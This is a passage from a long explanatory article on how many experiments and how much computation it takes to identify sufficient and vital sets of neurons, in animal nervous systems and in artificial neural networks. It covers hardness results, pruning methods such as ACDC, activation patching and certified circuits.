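The idea comes from an older method called *halving*. The learner considers every circuit up to a certain size that fits the counterexamples so far. It then proposes a model that gives, for each input, the output that most of these circuits give. A counterexample means that most of the circuits were wrong about that input, so it eliminates at least half of them.

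Suppose the circuit has 40 inputs and 100 gates, each with two inputs. There are 16 possible rules for each gate, and each of its inputs can come from at most 140 places, so there are at most about 2¹⁸²⁶ circuits. About 1,826 counterexamples are therefore enough to identify the right one. The obstacle is the calculation, because no computer could hold a vote among 2¹⁸²⁶ candidates. Bshouty and colleagues showed that a vote among a polynomial number of randomly chosen candidates can stand in for the full vote. The NP oracle helps pick random candidates that fit the counterexamples. Tamon notes strong cryptographic evidence that no polynomial-time method can learn all such circuits without the oracle.

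Ordinary experiments can be far less informative than counterexamples, and Tamon reports a more limited result for them. If someone with unlimited computing power could learn every system in a class with polynomially many experiments, then an NP oracle is enough to make the calculations fast on average too. The oracle doesn't help if the class requires more than polynomially many experiments.

For monotone systems, one can learn the whole table of results by keeping two lists, one of minimal sufficient sets and one of minimal vital sets. A known sufficient set settles every pattern that leaves all its members active. A known vital set settles every pattern that silences all its members. The procedure is:

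1. The oracle finds a silencing pattern that neither list settles, and the experimenter tests it.
2. If the behaviour occurs, the experimenter silences more parts one at a time, reactivating any part whose loss stops the behaviour. The parts that remain active form a new minimal sufficient set.
3. If the behaviour doesn't occur, the experimenter reactivates parts one at a time, silencing any part whose return restores the behaviour. The parts that remain silent form a new minimal vital set.
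4. When no unsettled pattern is left, the two lists determine the whole table.

In a system of n parts, finding each new minimal sufficient or minimal vital set takes at most n + 1 experiments. Suppose a system of 1,000 parts contains the monotone version of the four-part circuit, and the other 996 parts do nothing. The system has two minimal sufficient sets, {A, B} and {A, C, D}, and three minimal vital sets, {A}, {B, C} and {B, D}. So 5 × 1,001 = 5,005 experiments are enough to determine a table with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows.

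This works only if both lists are short. Angluin's system with 20 pairs of parts has only 21 minimal sufficient sets but 1,048,575 minimal vital sets. It also requires that many experiments in the worst case, even with an oracle.

### How much work P ≠ NP would guarantee

Even for the total work, P ≠ NP would rule out only polynomial growth. The work could still grow far more slowly than exponentially, for example as n raised to the power log₂(n). For the worm's 302 neurons, that is about 3 × 10²⁰, compared with about 8 × 10⁹⁰ for 2ⁿ.

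Growth can be even slower than that and still exceed every polynomial. In November 2026, Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The proof is about the *permanent*, a formula for a square grid of numbers that resembles the determinant but has no minus signs. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a circuit of additions and multiplications that computes the permanent of an n × n grid must have size at least 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)). The Ω means the exponent is at least some constant times (log n)^(4/3). This bound eventually exceeds any polynomial, but if the constant is 1, it is only about 102,000 at n = 302, just above n² = 91,204.

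Theorists used to rely on the *exponential time hypothesis* to get exponential bounds from NP-hardness. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n variables can be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Each condition offers three alternatives, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The hypothesis is that each added variable multiplies the worst-case number of steps needed to solve the problem by at least some fixed factor greater than 1.

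The hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, and a day later Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another, which a computer has checked. The o(n) in the title is an exponent that becomes negligible compared with n as n grows.

The new algorithm applies to Ramaswamy's clique circuits because the clique problem can be written as 3-SAT with a number of variables proportional to the number of people. The encoding uses one variable for each person, a condition for each pair of strangers that rules out choosing both, and some extra variables to count the people chosen. The algorithm can therefore find cliques, and with them the smallest sufficient sets in these circuits, in fewer than exponentially many steps. So these circuits can't be used to prove an exponential lower bound even on the total work, whether or not P equals NP.

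The new algorithms don't make the calculations practical, though. Szeider works out in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search for every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (conditions), and a human brain has only about 2³⁶ neurons.

P versus NP is still open. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the refutation had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and that the proof of VP ≠ VNP had then raised it to 96%.

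All these results are about worst cases. The eLife referees of Ramaswamy's paper pointed out that 3-SAT is hard only for a narrow range of parameters. With few conditions, solutions are usually easy to find, and with very many, contradictions soon appear. They added that even the worst case might not be exponentially hard for the circuits found in brains.

### When one experiment takes too long

Sharma and Srivastava's PSPACE-hardness result is about s, the number of steps in a single experiment. Ramaswamy's argument requires s to be small, but s can be enormous in circuits with feedback loops.

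In the circuit with a 40-digit counter, one experiment is enough to find out whether the output ever fires. The experimenter stimulates the input neuron and waits, possibly for 35 years. Knowing the right experiment in advance doesn't shorten the wait, and neither does building the circuit instead of simulating it, because the real circuit has to go through the same sequence of states. The hardness proof therefore doesn't show that an experimenter needs many experiments.

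### How many experiments fit into a lifetime?

The experiments can take longer than one animal lives, even when their number is far from exponential. Ramaswamy compares the number of neurons in nine species, from *C. elegans* to the elephant, with their average lifespan in seconds. He assumes each experiment takes one second and the next starts immediately. He then repeats the comparison for 100-millisecond experiments, in case researchers find a pattern of neural activity that can stand in for the behaviour.

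The table does the calculation for four species, using neuron counts from *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (Haspel, Boyden and colleagues, 2023) and rough lifespans of three weeks, two months, two years and 80 years:

| Animal | Neurons | Experiments at 1 second each | Per neuron | Per neuron at 100 ms each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 302 | 1.8 million | 6,000 | 60,000 |
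| Fruit fly | 130,000 | 5.2 million | 40 | 400 |
| Mouse | 70 million | 63 million | 0.9 | 9 |
| Human | 86 billion | 2.5 billion | 0.03 | 0.3 |

Silencing each of a mouse's neurons once, one at a time, would take slightly longer than the mouse's lifetime. Doing the same in a human would take about 2,700 years. Ramaswamy concludes that for most species of interest, a practical method has to use fewer experiments than there are neurons. The worm and the fly are exceptions.

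If each experiment took one second, a researcher could try every silencing pattern on only 20 neurons within the worm's lifetime, or 31 within a human's.

These figures are generous because they allow no time for sleep, growth or repeated trials. They also cover only one behaviour in one state of the animal. Ramaswamy notes that researchers would need further experiments to find out when each neuron matters during the behaviour. They would need still more to find out whether the animal recovers the behaviour if the neuron stays silent for a long time.

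### Sharing the experiments among many animals

If a thousand mice were used instead of one, the 70 million single-neuron experiments could be finished in less than a day, but an exhaustive search could cover only about ten more neurons.

Sharing also requires the animals to be alike, and Ramaswamy studies a single individual because neural circuits are thought to vary within a species. Suppose a behaviour depends on neurons A and B in one animal, but on A and C in another. A researcher silences C in the first animal and B in the second, and the behaviour survives both times. Combining the results would suggest that neither B nor C is vital, but B is vital in the first animal and C in the second.

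Researchers also need to know which neuron in one animal corresponds to which in another. They can't match individual neurons between two mice, but they can match cell types, and treating each type as one part would make n much smaller. Ramaswamy objects that several computations and behaviours depend on differences between neurons that are genetically similar and mixed together in the same tissue. Silencing the whole type would hide those differences.

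Worms are much better suited to pooling. Each of the 302 neurons in *C. elegans* has a recognisable counterpart in other worms, and researchers can identify the neurons using a genetic modification that colours them in a standard pattern. But Haspel and colleagues cite recent evidence that worms differ in their wiring and in what individual neurons encode, and they acknowledge considerable disagreement about how much. They propose measuring this variation so that simulated worms would differ from one another as much as real ones do.

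### A plan for the whole worm

Haspel and colleagues argue that researchers could work out how every neuron in *C. elegans* responds to its inputs, then combine the results into a simulation of the whole animal. Researchers have had most of the worm's wiring since 1986, but that isn't enough because it doesn't show how strong the connections are or how quickly they act. Earlier attempts to measure how the worm's neurons affect one another found only average effects, under the assumption that separate effects add up.

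In the proposed set-up, a system of tiny channels places ten paralysed worms under a microscope. Light activates some of their neurons while the microscope records all of them. The set-up therefore measures neural activity, and the researchers predict behaviour by connecting the simulated neurons to a simulated body. They leave out slow processes such as learning, which don't fit into recordings of a few minutes.

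One set-up could process about 50,000 worms a year. Haspel and colleagues consider that enough, with several set-ups running in parallel, to stimulate all of the roughly 90,000 pairs of neurons, counting each pair once in each order. To avoid aiming light at individual cells, they suggest breeding worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of being light-sensitive. Each worm would have about two such neurons on average. Among 90,000 worms, about four would have both neurons of any given pair light-sensitive, though often along with other neurons.

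Testing every group of three would take much longer. There are about 4.5 million, so testing one group per worm would take 91 years with a single set-up.

Haspel and colleagues base their estimate of the recording time on a guess that ten seconds of data are enough to learn how a neuron responds to a single input. A neuron whose response depends on K separate terms, each the effect of one input or the joint effect of several, then needs K times as long. The estimate also includes a factor of c², where c measures how much the remaining correlations between inputs interfere. Random stimulation weakens these correlations, and they expect it to bring c down to 3 or less. In their simulations of networks with 100 neurons, such stimulation improved predictions far more than longer recording did.

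With c = 3, the total is 9 × K × 10 seconds. Since the microscope records all the neurons at once, the same recordings serve for every neuron:

| Terms per neuron (K) | What the neuron's response can depend on | Recording time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | each of 30 inputs separately | 45 minutes |
| 1,000 | pairs of inputs as well | 25 hours |
| 10,000 | pairs and some larger groups | 10 days |
| 100,000 | many groups of three | 104 days |
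| 2³⁰ | every combination of 30 inputs | about 3,000 years |

Haspel and colleagues choose K = 10,000, which gives 900,000 seconds of recording, for example ten seconds from each of 90,000 worms. That is 250 hours, though they give it as 250 days. Processing the worms with a single set-up would take nearly two years, longer than recording them.

They stress that nobody knows the right value of K. The last row of the table extends their formula to a neuron that could respond differently to every combination of its inputs, the case that gives rise to the exponential bounds. The plan is feasible only if the worm's neurons are much simpler than that.

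If it succeeded, researchers would know the wiring and all the rules, which the NP-hardness proofs take as given. They could predict the effect of silencing any chosen group of neurons by running one simulation. Finding the smallest sufficient set among 2³⁰² possibilities could still be an enormous calculation, but it would require no more experiments on worms.

The same approach wouldn't work for a human brain, where a neuron in the cortex has around 10,000 inputs. Pairs of inputs alone would add about 50 million terms, which would require more than 140 years of recording by the same formula. Haspel and colleagues agree that measuring each neuron's response in this way seems infeasible. They hope instead that the worm data will show how to predict a neuron's responses from its connections and molecules, which researchers can map in much larger brains without stimulating each neuron.

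## How hard are the same questions for artificial neural networks?

In an artificial neural network, an experimenter can measure everything that Haspel and colleagues hope to measure in the worm. The experimenter can read every weight, set any part to any value, and repeat a run exactly. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) prove in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* that basic questions about sufficient sets are NP-hard even with this access. The paper calls it folklore that such access makes these networks far easier to reverse-engineer than brains, as many researchers expect.

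An experiment on such a network is a *run*, in which a computer works out the output for one input, usually with some parts of the network changed. Runs aren't strictly necessary for any system whose rules are all known, but a run is usually the easiest way to find a result. Because a run is itself a calculation, the distinction between experiments and computing matters much less than it does for animals. Hardness proofs set a minimum for the total computation, which for these networks is the work the experimenter has to do.

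### Ways to change a run

*Ablation* silences a neuron, usually by setting its output to zero. *Clamping* holds a neuron at some other chosen value. *Activation patching* replaces a neuron's activation, the value it passes on, with the one it had on a different input.

Patching takes three runs (*Failure by Interference*, 2025). The clean run uses an input that the model answers correctly, and the corrupt run uses an altered input that leads to a different answer. The third run mixes the two, so the experimenter can see how much one part of the model contributes to the difference in answers. Many researchers prefer patching to ablation because ablation sets a neuron to zero, a value it may never normally take.

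Researchers call a chosen subset of a network's parts a *circuit*. A circuit is a sufficient set if it gives the same output as the whole network when all the other parts are silenced.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) gives the complexity of many questions about circuits in *multilayer perceptrons*, which are networks made of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds the results and a constant called its *bias*, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Signals only move forward, so a run is always quick, unlike in Sharma and Srivastava's circuits with loops. Language models contain multilayer perceptrons, so the results also matter for anyone who studies those models neuron by neuron.

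### One input or every input

A circuit has *local* coverage if it matches the network on certain known inputs, and *global* coverage if it matches on every possible input. Suppose a network's output is on when input x or input y is on. When both are on, the neurons that carry the signal from x are enough to turn the output on, so they are locally sufficient. They are not globally sufficient, because they can't turn the output on when only y is on.

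One run checks whether a proposed circuit is sufficient for one input. Checking it by brute force for every setting of 40 on/off inputs would take about 1.1 trillion runs. The global problem is to find a circuit of limited size that is sufficient for all inputs. Problems of the form "is there a choice that works in every case?" make up a class called Σ₂ᵖ. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the global problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, meaning it is in this class and as hard as anything in it. The local version, for a single input, is only *NP-complete*, meaning NP-hard and itself in NP.

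The proof for the global version starts from the problem of deciding whether some k conditions from a list are enough to cover every input, given that the whole list does. For example, "x is on", "x is off" and "y is on" together cover every input. The first two are enough, but the first and third miss the case where x and y are both off. (The actual proof uses conditions on three variables each.) The corresponding network's output fires whenever at least one condition holds, so it always fires. A circuit for a single known input needs the neurons for only one condition that the input meets, while a circuit that works for every input needs the neurons for enough conditions to cover them all.

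This difference matters in practice because an experimenter can translate the local question into a form that SAT solvers accept. These programs often do well on NP-complete problems, even though such problems are hard in the worst case. The global question has no efficient translation of this kind unless Σ₂ᵖ is no harder than NP.

### A clique in four layers

The proof that the local question is NP-hard also uses the clique problem, but its construction is much simpler than Ramaswamy's spiking circuits. For example, if the friendships are ab, bc, ac and cd, and k = 3, one input neuron switches on a neuron for each of the four people. The next layer has a neuron for each friendship, which is on if the neurons for both friends are on. The output neuron is on if at least three friendship neurons are on.

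This network has ten neurons. A sufficient set needs the input, the output, three friendship neurons, and one neuron for each person in those friendships. The friendships ab, bc and ac involve only three people, so eight neurons are enough. Any other three friendships involve all four people and require nine. A sufficient set of eight neurons therefore exists exactly when three people are all friends with one another.

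The network has four layers no matter how many people there are, so keeping networks shallow doesn't make the problem easy. Looking only for small circuits doesn't make it easy either. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten neurons from 1,000, and choosing eleven instead multiplies that number by 90. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the problem is *W[1]-hard*. Under a conjecture somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, this rules out any method whose running time rises steeply with the size of the circuit but only gently with the size of the network. The problem remains W[1]-hard even if the network also has few layers, few inputs and outputs, and small weights and biases.

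Limiting both the depth and the width of the network helps, but only because it limits the total number of neurons, so the experimenter can try every subset of them.

### The other questions

Adolfi and colleagues ask similar questions about other kinds of circuit. In the table, u is a limit on the number of neurons, and the last column shows whether it is also hard to get close to the best possible size.

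| Question | One known input | Every input | Is a near-best size hard too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient set of at most u neurons? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | yes |
| Is there a minimal sufficient set of at most u neurons? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | open |
| Find a minimal sufficient set of any size | open | open | – |
| Find a quasi-minimal set of any size | polynomial | open | – |
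| Can ablating at most u neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | yes |
| Can clamping at most u neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | yes |
| Can patching at most u neurons produce a target output? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | yes |
| Is there a vital set of at most u neurons? | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | yes |
| Does the output survive the ablation of any u neurons in a given group? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard, in Π₂ᵖ | open |
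| Which neurons respond to one set of inputs but not to another? | polynomial | open | – |
| How many sufficient sets are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard | – |

Classes with "co" or Π in their names are counterparts of NP and Σ₂ᵖ in which a "no" answer has a short proof. #P contains the counting versions of NP problems. If P equalled NP, every yes-or-no question in the table would have a fast general method.

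The ablation question is less demanding than the one about vital sets, which Adolfi and colleagues call *necessary circuits*. In the four-part circuit from the beginning, for example, D answers the ablation question but isn't vital. To confirm that a set is vital, the experimenter has to consider every sufficient set, even for one input. (The question makes sense only for the neurons between input and output, since every sufficient set contains the input and output neurons.)

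A network's *robustness* is its ability to survive ablation. One run can show that a network isn't robust, but confirming that it is may take a run for every combination of neurons in the group being ablated. This is feasible if the group is small. Twenty neurons have about a million combinations, however large the rest of the network is.

Approximate answers are often hard to find as well. Unless P = NP, there is some percentage such that no fast method can always find a sufficient set within that percentage of the smallest size. A stronger result holds for vital sets on a single input, where no fast method can guarantee a set within any fixed multiple of the smallest size. Under further standard assumptions, Adolfi and colleagues also rule out fast methods that fail in only a very small number of cases and fast randomised methods that are right with high probability. These results don't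 rule out a fast method that fails on, say, 1% of networks.

### Circuits that pass their tests and fail elsewhere

Researchers sometimes find a circuit that matches a model on their test data but not on other inputs. Adolfi and colleagues attribute these *interpretability illusions* partly to the difference between local and global questions. Finding a circuit that matches the model on a dataset is a local problem, which is easier than the global problem of finding one that matches it on all inputs.

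A circuit that works for known inputs may fail for others, as in the example with x and y, even when a better circuit is easy to find. This part of the explanation needs no complexity theory. The theorem is needed to show that no fast general method can find small global circuits unless P = NP.

Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, measures the gap for a real classifier of handwritten digits, though for parts of the image rather than neurons. The classifier divides each image into 16 blocks, each with one of four values. On 510 test images, 11 blocks were enough to determine every prediction, but 15 are needed over all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible images. The top-left block was one of those that seemed unnecessary on the test images, but Simas gives two images that differ only in that block and receive different predictions. He didn't have to check every possible image because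 the classifier is a decision tree, whose branches sort the images into a manageable number of groups. He proves that for systems without such a structure, even checking whether one input can be dropped safely is coNP-complete.

Circuits can also fail very close to the inputs on which researchers tested them. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) compares ordinary pruning, which removes a part if the circuit still passes tests on sample images, with a version that requires a proof at every step. The proofs come from *verifiers*, programs that can prove limits on a network's output for a whole region of inputs without testing each one. Hadad and colleagues join a copy of the circuit to the full network and give both the same input. The verifier must then prove that their outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance for any image within a small distance of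 the sample images.

The parts in this experiment are single neurons for MNIST and filters, which detect the same pattern across the whole image, for the other datasets:

| Dataset | Parts in ordinary circuits | Ordinary circuits that stay faithful nearby | Parts in certified circuits | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
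| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Ordinary pruning took less than a second per circuit, but on every dataset, more than half of the circuits it found failed. The certified circuits, which stay faithful nearby, had on average only one to three more parts, so the failures in these networks were due to weak tests. Hadad and colleagues found the certified circuits despite the worst-case hardness.

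They also certify circuits against changes in the rest of the network. A certified circuit must give nearly the right output for any values of the other parts that some input in a chosen region could produce. Certification took 3 to 90 minutes per circuit. Ordinary circuits, found with the other parts fixed at zero or at their average values, passed in only 33% to 63% of cases.

Both guarantees cover only small regions of the input space. The networks are small image classifiers, most of them from an annual competition for verifiers. Verifiers can't yet handle the most advanced models.

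*Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a different guarantee, that the circuit won't change if someone adds or removes a limited number of examples. The method repeats the search on random subsets of the dataset and leaves parts undecided when the results for them differ too much. This stability means that the circuit doesn't depend on a few odd examples, but it doesn't prove that the circuit is faithful on new inputs.

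### Does pruning solve an easier problem?

The best-known pruning method for language models is ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023. It goes through a network's connections one at a time, replaces each connection's value with the value from a corrupted input, and removes the connection if the output barely changes.

Adolfi and colleagues argue that such a fast method is unlikely to solve the hard problems in the table, including the one about small minimal sufficient sets. They think it often gives interesting results because it suits an easier problem, finding a *quasi-minimal set*. This is a sufficient set with at least one part whose removal is known to stop the behaviour. A form of binary search finds such a set with very few tests, but the other parts may be unnecessary. If they are right, pruned circuits should often contain unnecessary parts, fail outside the test data,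 and vary with the details of the method.

An example from Hadad and colleagues shows how pruning can get stuck. Six parts feed an output that is on when an odd number of them are on:

- Part 1 copies the second of two inputs.
- Parts 2 and 3 both copy the first input.
- Parts 4 and 5 are both on when exactly one input is on.
- Part 6 is always off.

Parts 2 and 3 cancel each other, and so do parts 4 and 5, so the output always equals the second input. Part 1 alone would be enough. But pruning removes part 6 and then stops, whatever order it tries the parts in, because removing any one of the other five changes the output. To get further, it would have to remove parts 2 and 3 together. A method that did try larger groups might still end up with parts 2 and 4, a minimal sufficient set that is twice the minimum size.

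Experiments on language models provide some evidence that pruning finds sets of connections that are far from minimal. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used the pruning method ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The models' task was to continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting D after A B C D … A B C. Circuits from the same model differed, but in all except the smallest model, the connections that most of them shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Most of the circuits' other connections therefore contributed very little.

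The claim doesn't explain as well why the circuits are so small. In the largest model, the copying circuit that Bayat Makou and colleagues used to set ACDC's threshold contained only 2.6% of the 80,581 connections. A set of 80,000 connections with one known essential member would also be quasi-minimal, so finding a quasi-minimal circuit doesn't guarantee finding a small one. When Hadad and colleagues compared the two methods on their image classifiers, the binary search finished sooner, but one-at-a-time pruning found smaller circuits.

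The hardness proofs apply to finding a minimal sufficient set below a given size, so they also don't quite cover pruning, which accepts one of any size. The table includes the open question of whether a fast method can always find a minimal sufficient set of any size.

A single pass of pruning finds a minimal circuit if the system is monotone, meaning that a circuit that passes the test still passes when more parts are added to it. Hadad and colleagues show that their strictest test, which requires a circuit to give the right output whatever values the other parts take, makes the system monotone under two conditions. The region of inputs that determines the other parts' values must include the region on which the circuit has to match the network, and any mixture of values that the parts can take must count as possible.

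In monotone systems, researchers can also check whether a pruned circuit is the smallest possible. Every sufficient set must include at least one member of every vital set, so no sufficient set can be smaller than the smallest group that does this. In the monotone version of the four-part circuit, silencing parts one at a time reveals only the vital set {A}, so a sufficient set needs at least one part. Silencing pairs adds {B, C} and {B, D}. The smallest group that includes a member of each of these three sets is {A, B}, which is sufficient and therefore the smallest possible.

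Hadad and colleagues looked for vital sets of up to three parts, which takes at most 166,750 tests for a network with 100 parts. Some of their pruned circuits matched the resulting lower limit on size, so pruning had found a minimum sufficient set, the hardest kind to find in general. These were small networks. If the same result were common in larger ones, it would be strong evidence against the idea that pruning works by solving an easier problem. The more natural explanation would be that minimum sufficient sets are easier to find in trained networks than in the worst case.

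### How many runs current methods use

With 80,581 connections, the number of possible circuits has more than 24,000 digits. Practical methods avoid testing every circuit by rating each connection or part separately, or by fitting all of them to the same recordings.

Patching every part separately takes one run per part for each example. As *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) explains, *attribution patching* replaces these runs with an estimate. It uses two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which calculates the *gradient*, or how the output would respond to a tiny change in each part. Multiplying the gradient by the difference between a part's clean and corrupt activations gives the approximate effect of patching that part. A more accurate version, EAP-IG, averages gradients from several points between the two activations.

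In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) present CircuitLasso, a method that uses no interventions. It records the activations from one run per example, then uses regression to predict each part's activation from those of earlier parts, with a penalty that removes weak links.

Bayat Makou and colleagues used 1,050 training examples for each circuit. For that number of examples and their largest network, the approximate totals are:

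| Method | Work per example | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Patching each connection | one run per connection | 85 million runs |
| Attribution patching | two runs and one backward pass | 3,150 passes |
| Regression on activations | one run | 1,050 runs |

The first total is more manageable than it looks because graphics processors handle many examples at once. All the circuit extraction in the study by Bayat Makou and colleagues took about 736 hours of processor time. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that ACDC takes about five hours for a single prompt in GPT-2 Large, an older language model, while gradient methods take less than ten seconds.

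Methods that need less computation can be much less accurate. On the copying task, Bayat Makou and colleagues compared circuits of the same size in the models above 160 million parameters. Circuits from ACDC kept 79% to 99% of the model's accuracy, while those from EAP-IG kept only 2% to 15%. Gradient methods such as EAP-IG score each connection independently, so the highest-scoring connections may not form a working path. *Failure by Interference*, which studies how language models balance parentheses, rejected gradient methods because the circuits they found weren't faithful enough.

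Yin and colleagues compared two methods for finding circuits, EAP-IG and CircuitLasso, on a benchmark of small transformers whose true circuits are known. Over 17 tasks, EAP-IG averaged 2.98 wrong or missing connections and CircuitLasso averaged 3.16. CircuitLasso took 16 seconds per task and EAP-IG took 49. The researchers also used CircuitLasso to select features in a model with 9 billion parameters, which took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for a method based on patching.

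Because regression involves no intervention, the links it finds may be correlational rather than causal, although any influence must run from earlier layers to later ones. One circuit Yin and colleagues found links a feature for hunger and thirst to a feature for words ending in "-self", which they consider a spurious correlation from the training data. They don't claim that the strength of a link measures its causal effect.

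A circuit's apparent accuracy also depends on how researchers test it. Many studies keep all of a part's outgoing connections if at least one of its connections is in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the circuit's own connections.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a perfect search may not produce a unique answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to tell whether exactly one of its two inputs was on. The network was small enough for them to try every circuit, and 85 always gave the right output.

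They then looked for ways to read each circuit as a set of logic gates. A reading counted as valid if every neuron's activations matched its gate. Each circuit had about 536 valid readings on average, for a total of more than 45,000. They also tried the reverse, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that behaved like their steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

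These numbers overstate how many rival explanations there are, because the whole network is itself one of the 85 circuits and others may also contain smaller ones. But Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the circuit-first approach rose from 38 to 910,000, even though they left out the largest circuits. Training the network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks.

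Researchers could search only the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and they found 3,209 valid circuits there. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

Adolfi and colleagues point out that networks with a lot of redundancy have many circuits, which makes it easier to find one but harder to know what that circuit explains. Counting the circuits would show how serious the problem is, but this is #P-complete even for one input.

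However, two different circuits don't always represent two different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the copying task the same and extracted separate circuits for common and rare words. The circuits for rare words were larger and contained different connections. But connections that appeared only in the circuits for one group of words also improved performance on the others, and activations from one group could stand in for those from another. Repeated extractions with words of the same frequency also gave different circuits.

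To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to either copy an answer from the prompt or recall a memorised one, depending on a cue in the prompt. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that copying and recall relied on different groups of components, and the tests correctly showed that the circuits did different things. For the copying task, the tests could have missed differences in accuracy smaller than about one to three percentage points. They also could not detect specialisation inside a single component.

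Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore recommend extracting a circuit several times and keeping only the connections that appear in most of the results. Researchers should also test each circuit on the inputs used to find the others before concluding that the circuits work differently.

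## Which weaker questions can be answered with few experiments?

Ramaswamy suggested that theorists list questions about neural circuits in order of how many experiments each one takes, to help experimenters design studies. One question he contributed is how to find a quasi-minimal set, which is a sufficient set with at least one part known to be essential to it. This takes few experiments however the neurons are connected. Other questions can be answered with few experiments if the system is monotone, or if the experimenter asks about only a few of its parts.

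### Finding a breaking point

Adolfi and colleagues call the essential part a *breaking point*. To find one, the experimenter puts the parts in a fixed order and considers silencing part 1, then parts 1 and 2, and so on until every part is silent. The behaviour occurs at the start of this sequence and not at the end, so it must disappear at some step. Binary search finds such a step without testing every one. The experimenter tests the middle of the sequence, keeps the half that starts with the behaviour and ends without it, and repeats.

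Suppose a system has eight parts, only three of which affect its behaviour. Part 6 (A) triggers the behaviour, part 4 (B) blocks it, and part 2 (C) stops B from blocking it. The experimenter knows only that the behaviour occurs when all the parts are active and does not occur when all are inactive.

| Experiment | Silenced | Left active | Behaviour? | Where the behaviour disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
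| 1 | 1 to 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | yes | between steps 4 and 8 |
| 2 | 1 to 6 | 7, 8 | no | between steps 4 and 6 |
| 3 | 1 to 5 | 6, 7, 8 | yes | at step 6 |

After three experiments, the experimenter knows that {6, 7, 8} is a sufficient set and that part 6 is a breaking point.

This system isn't monotone. Silencing parts 1 and 2 stops the behaviour, because nothing keeps B off any more, but silencing parts 3 and 4 as well restores it. The behaviour disappears twice in the sequence, at step 2 and at step 6, and the experimenter has found only one of these points.

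The search works anyway. At every stage, the experimenter has one set that produces the behaviour and another, later in the sequence, that doesn't. They test the set halfway between. If it produces the behaviour, it replaces the earlier set, and if not, it replaces the later one. Either way, the experimenter still has a set that works followed by one that doesn't, now half as far apart. Once the two sets are neighbours, they differ by a single part, which is the breaking point. This argument doesn't depend on the results for the skipped sets, so it holds for any system.

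With n parts, the search takes log₂(n) experiments, rounded up. That is 10 for 1,000 parts, 27 for a mouse's 70 million neurons and 37 for 100 billion parts. If the behaviour varies between trials, the experimenter has to repeat each experiment, but running each one ten times brings the total for 100 billion parts to only 370. The experimenter can also easily check for mistakes along the way, because the answer is right as long as the two final sets give the results they should.

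### How the order changes the answer

The experimenter could also have silenced C first and A second. In that order, every set after the first lacks either C or A, and all three experiments fail. The quasi-minimal set is then the whole system, with C as its breaking point. This satisfies the definition but rules out no components. C isn't vital, because A alone produces the behaviour.

Large sets are likely whenever the order is random and the system has several vital parts. Silencing any vital part stops the behaviour, so the search must end at or before the first vital part in the order. If 9 of 1,000 parts are vital, the first comes at about position 100 on average, which leaves a set of at least 900 parts. In a human brain, the first experiment would silence around 50 billion randomly chosen neurons, which would presumably stop almost any behaviour.

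A better order leaves the important parts until last. Ramaswamy allows any rule for choosing the next neuron, such as the one with the highest firing rate. For artificial networks, Adolfi and colleagues suggest a rule based on gradients. Neither rule guarantees a small set. Ramaswamy describes the search as a heuristic for finding a group of neurons to study in detail, some of which may have nothing to do with the behaviour.

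Combining several searches can rule out more parts than a single search. Every sufficient set contains all the vital parts, so the first search showed that none of parts 1 to 5 is vital. If the experimenter repeats the search in reverse order, starting with part 8, three more experiments give the set {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. Only part 6 belongs to both sets, so no other part can be vital. The two searches reduce eight candidates to one in six experiments, again without assuming that the system is monotone.

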